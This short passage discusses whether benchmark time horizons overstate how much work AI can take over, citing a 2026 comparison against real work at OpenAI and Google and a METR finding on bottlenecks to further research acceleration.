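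Benchmarks may exaggerate how much of the remaining work AI can take over. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from the ECI with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those measured at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google, and the gap was growing. This gap is a strong reason not to treat a benchmark time horizon as the length of project a company can hand over to AI, though AI can still speed up research by doing many short tasks.

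METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, so outside forecasters still have to guess what upper limit to set in their own models.
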